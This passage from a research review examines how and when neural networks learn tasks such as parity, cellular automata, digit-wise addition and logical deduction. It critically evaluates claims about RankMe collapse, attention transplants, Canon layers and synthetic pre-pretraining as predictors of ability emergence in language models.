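MLP-Mixer replaces attention with a fixed, learned mixture of positions. It learned the parity maps about ten times faster than the transformer but did worse on cellular automata. This is probably because a parity map has the same hidden subsets for every input, which suits a fixed mixture. In a cellular automaton, MLP-Mixer has to learn the three-cell window separately at each position, whereas attention can represent it once.

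Depth can reverse the two tasks' order of difficulty. On the parity map with three of 16 bits, a one-layer transformer learned reliably, while models with eight or 12 layers did not learn the task in 10,000 steps. On cellular automata with 64 rules, one layer wasn't enough, and performance improved with every increase in depth. The researchers also split a fixed width into 128 tiny heads, and the transformer still learned the parity map quickly but learned cellular automata much more slowly.

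Recurrent networks' results depend heavily on the version of the task. In Delétang and colleagues' experiments, recurrent networks solved full parity even on sequences far longer than those in training. But xLSTM, Mamba and several other recurrent designs made almost no progress on the map whose 16 outputs each depend on a different set of three of the 16 input bits. For full parity, the network only has to store one bit, the answer so far. For the map, it has to store the input or keep 16 running answers.

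Changing the architecture can also remove the obstacle that made a task hard. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) applies the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs. This gives the transformer the loop that RASP-L lacks. The looped model generalized to longer inputs better than the paper's baselines on tasks such as copying, parity and addition.

### The order of subskills within a task

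A designer's order can also be wrong within a single task. People add from the units upwards because each column may need a carry from the one to its right. *Shattered Compositionality* trains transformers with about 10 million parameters to add four numbers between 0 and 999. The models learned the thousands digit of the answer first, then the hundreds, tens and units. The order was the same when they wrote the answer backwards, starting with the units.

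The paper explains this by how much each input digit alone helps predict the answer's digits. If one number's hundreds digit is 9 instead of 0, the total rises by 900, which usually changes the thousands digit. The units digit of the answer is the sum of four input digits modulo 10, and because those digits are random, knowing only one of them doesn't help predict it. The units digit resembles parity in this respect, although a person would consider it the easiest part.

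The paper measures this with mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity tells you nothing about another. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the hundreds, tens and units digits of one input, and let e₀ to e₃ be the digits of the answer from thousands to units. Then

I(a₁; e₀) > 0, but I(aᵢ; eⱼ) = 0 for every j > 0

Once the carry is known, lower digits become informative as well:

I(aᵢ; eᵢ | cᵢ₋₁) > 0

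where cᵢ₋₁ is the carry from column i into the next higher column. If the units column carries nothing and one of its digits is 7, for example, the units digit of the answer must be 7, 8 or 9. Learning a higher digit may lead the network to represent the carry, which then helps it learn the next digit down.

The researchers tested this by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. Accuracy on the lower digits stayed close to chance even after hundreds of thousands of steps. Random answers could also have disrupted training in general, so in another run they kept the correct answers but left the thousands digit out of the loss. The three lower digits still had error rates near 90 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. This is strong evidence that, in this setting, learning the higher digit helps the network learn the lower ones.

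The acquisition step for whole sums therefore mostly reflects when the network learns the units digit. Two networks could learn the thousands digit at very different times and still have the same acquisition step.

Networks learned the digits of the answer in a different order when multiplying a number of up to 40 digits by a one-digit number. They learned the units digit early and also learned digits from the highest down. The units digit is easier here because it depends on only two input digits, such as the 1 and the 8 in 345,901 × 8.

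In sorting, the networks first learned to use the lengths of the numbers. They then learned to compare the thousands, hundreds, tens and units at about the same time, although later digits should matter only when all earlier ones are equal. Some errors mixed parts of different inputs, for example by swapping the last digits of two numbers. These mixing errors occurred in 6.6 per cent of cases when the hundreds and units digits of the two middle numbers implied opposite orders, as in 6,589 and 6,682, and in 3.6 per cent when they implied the same order.

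Learning one subskill can also temporarily damage another. The network first got better at comparing pairs that differed only in the thousands digit, then got worse around step 200, while it was learning to answer "equal". With too few checkpoints, an experimenter could miss the setback or mistake it for noise.

Models trained on addition learned the higher digits first across seeds, several ways of encoding position and sizes of up to 100 million parameters. A model that recomputes attention over the whole preceding sequence for each new token also learned the higher digits first, but its error on the units later fell below its error on the tens.

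In *Shattered Compositionality*, networks learned faster when they wrote the answer in the usual order, whereas Zhou and colleagues' networks learned faster with the digits reversed. The latter added two much longer numbers, of up to 45 digits, with the digit positions marked. The difference in length may explain the conflicting results, because a carry can travel further in longer numbers, which gives the reversed order a larger advantage than it has with three-digit numbers. However, nobody has varied these conditions one at a time.

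### What would settle the question

The best test would be to publish a ranking before training and compare it with the step at which models learn each task, across several architectures and seeds. The most useful tasks are those on which the theories disagree. Full parity of 32 bits and the parity of two out of 32 are a good pair, because full parity is harder by sensitivity but easier by the number of candidate subsets. Each task should have a single output bit, so that copying can't help. Sorting and parity would distinguish a ranking by class of machine from one by program length.

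Zhou and colleagues ran a small comparison of this kind on generalization. The task was to say whether all of 20 bits were ones. In training, the last five bits were always ones, so a network could ignore them and still answer correctly. A rival theory, which favours functions of low polynomial degree (closely related to sensitivity), predicts that the network will ignore them. The shortest RASP-L program looks for a zero anywhere in the string, so the program-length theory predicts that the network will check all 20 bits. The transformer got every test right when the zero was among the last five bits, which matches the program-length prediction. One task is not enough to decide between the theories in general, and the experiment did not measure when the network learned.

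For acquisition order, one can score a ranking by

(pairs in the predicted order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Six tasks make 15 pairs, so a ranking that orders 12 pairs correctly scores (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6, while random rankings average 0. The baseline should be a ranking by input length, since a theory that does no better adds little for a designer. If several tasks are still unlearned when a run ends, the experimenter should count them as tied or train for longer.

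Even a correct theory won't always score 1. In the parity maps, all the output bits have subsets of the same size, yet runs with different seeds learned the bits in different orders. The agreement between two runs of the same model with different seeds gives a rough idea of how well any ranking could do.

The results on depth make it unlikely that a ranking of tasks alone could pass this test. If parity maps are easier than cellular automata for shallow transformers but harder for deep ones, any fixed order must be wrong for one of the two groups. A successful theory would have to account for the architecture, and probably the training mixture too. When Zhou and colleagues trained their networks on more sums with long carries, the networks began to generalize to longer numbers in the usual digit order as well.

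## Do findings on small tasks carry over to language models?

Researchers who say that a finding on small tasks carries over to language models may mean that the same phenomenon occurs there, that it has the same cause, or that a measurement on small tasks predicts what happens in a large training run. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't necessarily support the others. For example, two networks can both produce repetitive output early in training for different reasons. Even when the cause is shared, knowing it may not help forecast when a larger model will learn to add.

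### Repetition early in pre-training

Gopalani and Hu found that during the loss plateau on their sliding-sum task, a network repeats its outputs and its internal vectors become nearly parallel. They looked for both effects in Pythia models with 14 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. They gave each checkpoint 100 school science questions, generated eight tokens per question, and compared the last-layer vectors behind those eight predictions. The average cosine between these vectors was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps, when many answers were just one token repeated, such as a line break. In OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, the cosine was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest available checkpoint, and about 0.43 at step 600.

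The repetition therefore occurs in both settings, but the cause may differ. Some tokens are far more common than others in ordinary text, and a model that has learned only these frequencies makes nearly the same prediction at every position, so it repeats itself if it always outputs the most probable token. Frequencies can't explain the repetition on the sliding-sum task, where all the outputs are about equally common. Gopalani and Hu changed the attention of their small networks but only observed the language models, so they didn't test whether slow attention learning causes the repetition there.

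### Transplanting attention patterns

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* tests a cause inside language models, using ten seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to continue the repeated sequence, but the training step at which they learned it varied widely. Three other tasks gave similar results, including choosing the right name, as in the sentence about John and Mary.

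In the training runs shown in the paper, the probability of the correct token stayed low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Pythia's checkpoints are far enough apart that the change may have been fairly gradual between them.

To find what had changed, the researchers compared the last checkpoint that failed with the first that succeeded. They gave both the same prompt, copied one head's attention pattern from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, and left everything else unchanged. They tested every head this way and selected the 16 whose patterns most increased the probability of the correct token. Copying these patterns together recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and copying fewer recovered less. On the repeated sequence, heads that had spread their attention almost evenly in the earlier checkpoint attended to the previous token or to the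 token to be copied in the later one. These two behaviors make up the mechanism behind induction heads.

This agrees with the results on small tasks, where networks learned quickly once researchers supplied the right attention. The earlier Pythia checkpoint could also already do most of the remaining computation if it attended to the right tokens.

The researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on one prompt and measured their combined effect on that same prompt, so testing those heads on new prompts would be fairer. Transplanting other components for comparison would also help. Gopalani and Hu made such a comparison on the sliding-sum task, which is why their result points to attention in particular.

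A transplant also shows only what the model lacked just before it succeeded, not why it took thousands of steps to get there. To find out why, researchers have to change attention during pre-training. Chen and colleagues came closest, with their penalty on grammatical attention in BERT.

Together, these experiments make it plausible that slow attention learning is a shared cause of late emergence, at least for abilities that depend on finding particular earlier tokens. They don't cover abilities that depend mainly on stored facts.

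### RankMe and the early collapse

The most direct claim about prediction comes from Billa, whose main signal is RankMe, the estimate of how many dimensions a network's vectors effectively use. The calculation starts from the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which describe how far the vectors extend along a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares pᵢ, and

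RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Two vectors are enough to show how it behaves.

| Vectors | Cosine | Singular values | Shares | RankMe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1.34 and 0.45 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.75 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 1.41 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

Nearly parallel vectors have a low RankMe, so Billa may be measuring partly the same early change as Gopalani and Hu.

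Billa calculated RankMe separately for each task, from the last layer's vectors on 200 examples. For every task and network size, RankMe fell sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps, then recovered. Billa calls this fall a collapse, and its lowest point a precursor of an ability if it comes before the acquisition step. For the tasks Billa classes as hard (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication), the lowest point came before the acquisition step in all 54 cases, which covered six network sizes and three seeds per task.

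This record is less impressive than it looks because the low point comes so early. At the middle difficulty level, the first hard task in the main runs appeared at step 2,600, so any event in the first 1,000 steps, such as the learning rate reaching its peak, would have preceded all the hard tasks. Billa also sorts tasks into easy and hard by when the networks learn them relative to this early phase, so the hard tasks come after the collapse almost by definition.

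An appendix table lists a lower precursor rate of 89 per cent for the networks with 25 and 85 million parameters, probably eight of nine cases across all three difficulty levels. The exception may be one-digit multiplication, which the larger network learned by step 500, when the collapse may not have finished. If so, the precursor rate mainly reflects how late a network learns each task.

### When the ability never arrives

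A signal can warn that an ability is coming only if it looks different when the ability never arrives. Billa's testbed offers little evidence on this because the networks eventually learned almost everything. The smallest network never learned to multiply two-digit numbers, which could have served as a test, but Billa leaves this case out of the precursor count because there is no acquisition step to compare with.

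Pythia provides a better test. Billa first tried seven benchmarks, covering abilities such as verb agreement and simple arithmetic. RankMe reached its lowest point between steps 32 and 256 on all seven, and none showed a precursor. Billa attributes this to the tasks being easy for these models. Billa then screened seven more benchmarks for one that the 2.8-billion-parameter model learned late, and chose logical deduction, which requires working out an order from several clues.

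| Logical deduction | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest RankMe | 6.8, at step 32 | 7.8, at step 32 |
| Recovery of RankMe | by step 1,000 | by step 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 28% at step 100,000, then down to 4% | 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000, 50% at step 143,000 |

Both models went through nearly the same collapse and recovery, but only the larger one reached 50 per cent accuracy. Taken as a forecast, the signal was right once and wrong once. Its value as a warning can be written as

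(share of learned abilities with the signal) − (share of unlearned abilities with the signal)

A perfect signal scores 1. One that appears every time scores 0, as RankMe does on these two models.

Billa reports that the collapse and recovery preceded the ability by about 49,000 steps on the larger model. This gap seems to run from the recovery at step 1,000 to step 50,000, when accuracy was only 24 per cent. The task in its original form is multiple choice with three, five or seven options, so 24 per cent may be no better than guessing. Accuracy did not reach 50 per cent until the final step, 143,000, and measured to that point the gap would be about 142,000 steps. Because the recovery came so early, the length of the gap depends almost entirely on when the model learned the task.

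Billa concludes that RankMe can indicate whether an ability will emerge, but not the order in which abilities will emerge. Among the hard tasks, the level RankMe fell to did not predict which one a network would learn first. The result for Pythia-410M suggests that RankMe can't indicate whether an ability will emerge either.

### Linear probes and frozen layers

Billa also found that linear probes trained on the last layer could read correct answer tokens before the networks met the standard for acquisition. In some tasks, much of this difference arises because Billa scored the probes by character and the networks by whole answer. Just before the smallest network acquired two-digit addition, the probe got 75 per cent of characters right, while the network got 43 per cent of answers right. If each character has an independent 75 per cent chance of being right, 42 per cent of three-digit answers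 will be entirely right.

For parity, a probe that had learned only to spell "ODD" and "EVEN" would get half the first letters wrong but about 86 per cent of all characters right, and the reported scores are 87 to 94 per cent. Copying is better evidence of hidden learning, because the smallest network got no five-digit answers entirely right while the probe got 81 per cent of the characters right. If errors were independent, that character accuracy would make about 35 per cent of answers entirely correct.

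Billa found that the collapse was strongest in the layers nearest the output in all 32 combinations of task and network size tested. Neither RankMe nor the probes show that the collapse helps the network learn, and Billa tried to test this with the layer-freezing experiment. When the smallest network's input layer was frozen, the network learned three-digit addition earlier in one run but later with another seed. Billa accepts that the experiment gives no reliable causal evidence.

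### What the collapse may reflect

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked RankMe during the training of OLMo models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. They found the same rapid collapse at the start of pre-training, then an expansion, then a compression in which the vectors keep their variation along a few main directions and lose it along others. Performance on downstream tasks improved significantly as the compression began. It may therefore be better to look for warnings in changes at that stage than in the collapse, although the timing alone doesn't show that these changes can predict a particular ability.

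Li and colleagues show that such phases can arise when tokens differ greatly in frequency and a model's vectors have far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens. Billa's networks don't meet the second condition, because their vectors have at least 128 dimensions and their vocabulary has only 41 tokens. The collapse still occurs in these networks, so either it has another cause there or it doesn't require both conditions.

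Billa suggests that the low point in RankMe shows how many dimensions a task requires. For modular arithmetic it is about 2.0 at every network size, which would fit numbers arranged on a circle. But Nanda and colleagues' main network used five circles, which take up to ten dimensions. The low point also usually comes long before Billa's networks can do modular arithmetic, so it can hardly describe the method they eventually learn. A network that gives almost the same answer to every question would also have a low RankMe.

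RankMe does transfer well between models in one respect, since researchers can use its values in a small language model to predict those in one about 17 times the size. When Billa ranked the seven original benchmarks by RankMe, the order was the same in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and only two neighbouring benchmarks swapped places in Pythia-2.8B. For six of the seven benchmarks, RankMe's low point in Pythia-2.8B was within 22 per cent of its low point in Pythia-160M.

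However, these models share an architecture and training data, so the result doesn't show that we can predict a language model from networks trained on sorting and sums. The RankMe order may also come largely from how varied the prompts are, since random passages of text had the highest RankMe and sums written in a fixed format were at or near the bottom. Finally, predicting RankMe isn't the same as predicting when the model will learn to do something.

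### Small tasks for comparing architectures

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1*, Allen-Zhu (2025) makes the stronger claim that small tasks reveal differences between architectures that natural pre-training hides. He designed five tasks for models with up to about 100 million parameters. In one, Mano, the network has to work out nested arithmetic modulo 23 without writing intermediate steps. For example, (5 × 7) + (3 − 9) equals 29, so the answer is 6. In another, Depo, the input lists which item follows which, and the network has to find the item several links away from a starting point. Allen-Zhu leaves out copying because small, shallow networks solve it too easily to separate good architectures from poor ones.

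Experiments on these tasks led him to propose Canon layers, which add to each token's vector a weighted sum of that vector and the vectors of the three tokens before it. These layers improved transformers and several linear models, which compress the preceding text into a fixed-size memory instead of attending to every earlier token. With Canon layers, a simple linear model called gated linear attention (GLA) did about as well as the more elaborate Gated DeltaNet.

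In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2025), Allen-Zhu tested these findings with 64 pre-training runs on ordinary text, using models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. The table compares these runs with smaller ones that used 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens.

| Finding on the small tasks | 100 billion tokens | 1–2 trillion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
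| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Gain in every matched comparison |
| With Canon layers, GLA matches Gated DeltaNet | Similar, but within the noise | Within 0.3 points on average |
| Linear models are worse at retrieving facts from the input | Some gap | Clear gap with 500 tokens of unrelated text |
| Linear models are slower to learn retrieval over several links | All models fail with two links | Nearly all models close to guessing |

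The result for Canon layers is the best evidence here that small tasks can predict something about large runs. At 8 billion parameters, models with Canon layers averaged 67.7 per cent over 13 benchmarks, compared with 66.9 per cent for models without them. The gain is small, but at every model size the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them. The models with Canon layers also used a different position encoding, so the comparison tests the two changes together. Allen-Zhu tuned the learning rate for each configuration, which matters because badly tuned baselines often exaggerate the benefit of a new design.

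Not every prediction from the small tasks held. Canon layers never made performance worse on those tasks, but in the large runs they lowered the MMLU score of the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba2, another linear model, by 2 to 3 points throughout the second half of training. The model's average over all the benchmarks did not change.

Retrieval over several links is harder to assess. Allen-Zhu's test gives three people's birth years, states that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks when one of the second three was born. Guessing among the three years would be right 33 per cent of the time. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did clearly better, at about 50 per cent, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Allen-Zhu argues that the small tasks show which architecture is better at this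 skill, and that pre-training on natural text is too insensitive to do so.

Scores near chance can't rank architectures, so the large runs have not confirmed the small-task ranking. If agreement counts as support and disagreement is blamed on an insensitive large run, no result could count against the small-task ranking. A better test would add enough examples of the skill to ordinary training text for the large models to learn it, then check whether the architectures rank in the same order as on the small tasks.

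The tasks, the Canon layers and the large runs all come from one researcher, Allen-Zhu. He has published the code and results, so others can check them, but an independent group might choose different baselines. Gated DeltaNet entered the small-task paper only in its second version, so the papers don't establish that he made his prediction about it before he had seen any large-scale results.

Even if these comparisons carried over fully to language models, they would provide little evidence about when abilities emerge, because they rank architectures. Allen-Zhu includes examples of intermediate difficulty so that skills emerge early and consistently. This makes architectures easier to compare, but it removes much of the variation in timing that researchers study with other testbeds. The closest result to a timing measurement is that the 8-billion-parameter transformer with Canon layers needed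 about 30 per cent fewer tokens to reach the same MMLU score. That figure comes from the large runs, and the small tasks did not predict it.

A run on a small task takes 10 to 128 GPU-hours, while training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 40,000 and costs roughly $100,000. Because the small runs are so much cheaper, even an imperfect ranking of designs from them can help researchers decide which few to test at full size.

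### Synthetic data before text

Researchers also train language models on synthetic tasks. In pre-pretraining, a model trains briefly on generated data before training on ordinary text. If this helps, the model has learned something useful from the tasks, but that doesn't show that findings about when small networks learn those tasks apply to language models.

In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested the method on models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters. In most of their experiments, the models trained for 500 steps, or about a billion tokens, on sequences of interleaved brackets in which every opening bracket eventually closes. This bracket training raised the average score over ten benchmarks by at least 0.6 points in nine of the 12 combinations of four text mixtures and three model sizes. Training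 on extra text for the same 500 steps instead made little difference. In one comparison at 3 billion parameters, the model with bracket training scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens of text, while the model without it scored 62.0 after 84 billion.

Earlier researchers had attributed such gains to grammar, since sentences also contain nested structures. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no consistent improvement in grammatical judgement, but in all 12 combinations the models became better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text. Training on cellular automata, which have no nesting, helped about as much as training on the brackets. Both tasks require a model to find a particular earlier position, so learning useful attention patterns may partly explain the gains. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test this by changing attention.

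Training first on other algorithmic tasks can lower a model's performance. When models with 3 billion parameters first trained on removing duplicates from a list, their average score fell by 7.2 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a model can do this task by keeping a record of the symbols it has seen, without finding where they occurred. This explanation is a guess, since they tested only one task of this kind. The result shows that a task can have exact answers and a short algorithm and still be poor preparation for text.

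Other studies disagree about how useful the method is. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) found that cellular automata worked better than ordinary web text in the preliminary phase. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that data from simple algorithms can add abilities that ordinary training data does not provide, and that the benefits persist after further training on specific tasks. According to *PRECOCIAL* (2026), earlier work with bracket languages let a 1-billion-parameter model reach the same final loss with 33 per cent fewer tokens.

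Despite that saving, final loss in the largest of these bracket experiments fell by only about 0.6 per cent, according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026). In that paper's own experiments, repeating ordinary text helped more than training on the synthetic data, even when new text was scarce, and models gradually lost what they had learned from the synthetic data. Yamaguchi and colleagues still found higher benchmark scores after 100 billion tokens of text. Both results could be right, because an early advantage can have lasting effects after the model has lost the skill that produced it.

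### A fair test of prediction

To test whether small tasks can predict when language models acquire abilities, researchers would have to register forecasts before a large training run and count how many fail. They could, for example, add generated sums, sorting problems and parity questions to ordinary text, with each task making up a known share of the data. Using a small testbed, they would estimate the probability that the large model will reach a stated accuracy on each task by step 10,000, by step 50,000 and by the end. They would have to include tasks that the model may never learn.

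The Brier score can measure whether the forecasts are useful. Suppose a model eventually learns 14 of 20 tasks. A forecaster who is certain that it will learn all of them scores 0 on the 14 successes and 1 on the six failures, for an average of 0.30, where lower is better. Someone who gives every task a 70 per cent chance averages 0.21, even without distinguishing between tasks. The early collapse appears for every task, so people who treat it as proof that the ability is coming would make the first forecast.

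The forecasts should also beat simple alternatives, such as predicting that the model will learn the most common tasks first or reusing the results from a slightly smaller model. Because the step at which a model learns a task varies between seeds, a forecast for a single run should give a range of steps. With several runs, forecasters could predict how many runs will have learned the task by each step.

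A test that needs less compute could use the existing Pythia runs. Researchers could develop a prediction rule on five seeds of one size, then apply it unchanged to early checkpoints of the other five, using abilities that nobody has yet measured in those runs. This would test whether early changes inside a language model predict its later abilities, but not whether findings on small tasks do.

Billa lists three predictions for future work. First, RankMe for modular arithmetic should still fall to about 2 in models with billions of parameters. Second, a model should show precursors only for tasks that are hard for it. Third, changes in a model's RankMe should be predictable from a model one hundredth its size. The first and third could turn out false, but they concern RankMe rather than the emergence of abilities. The second needs a definition of difficulty that doesn't depend on when the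 model learns the task. A more useful prediction would list, before training, several hard tasks that a particular model will learn and several that it won't.
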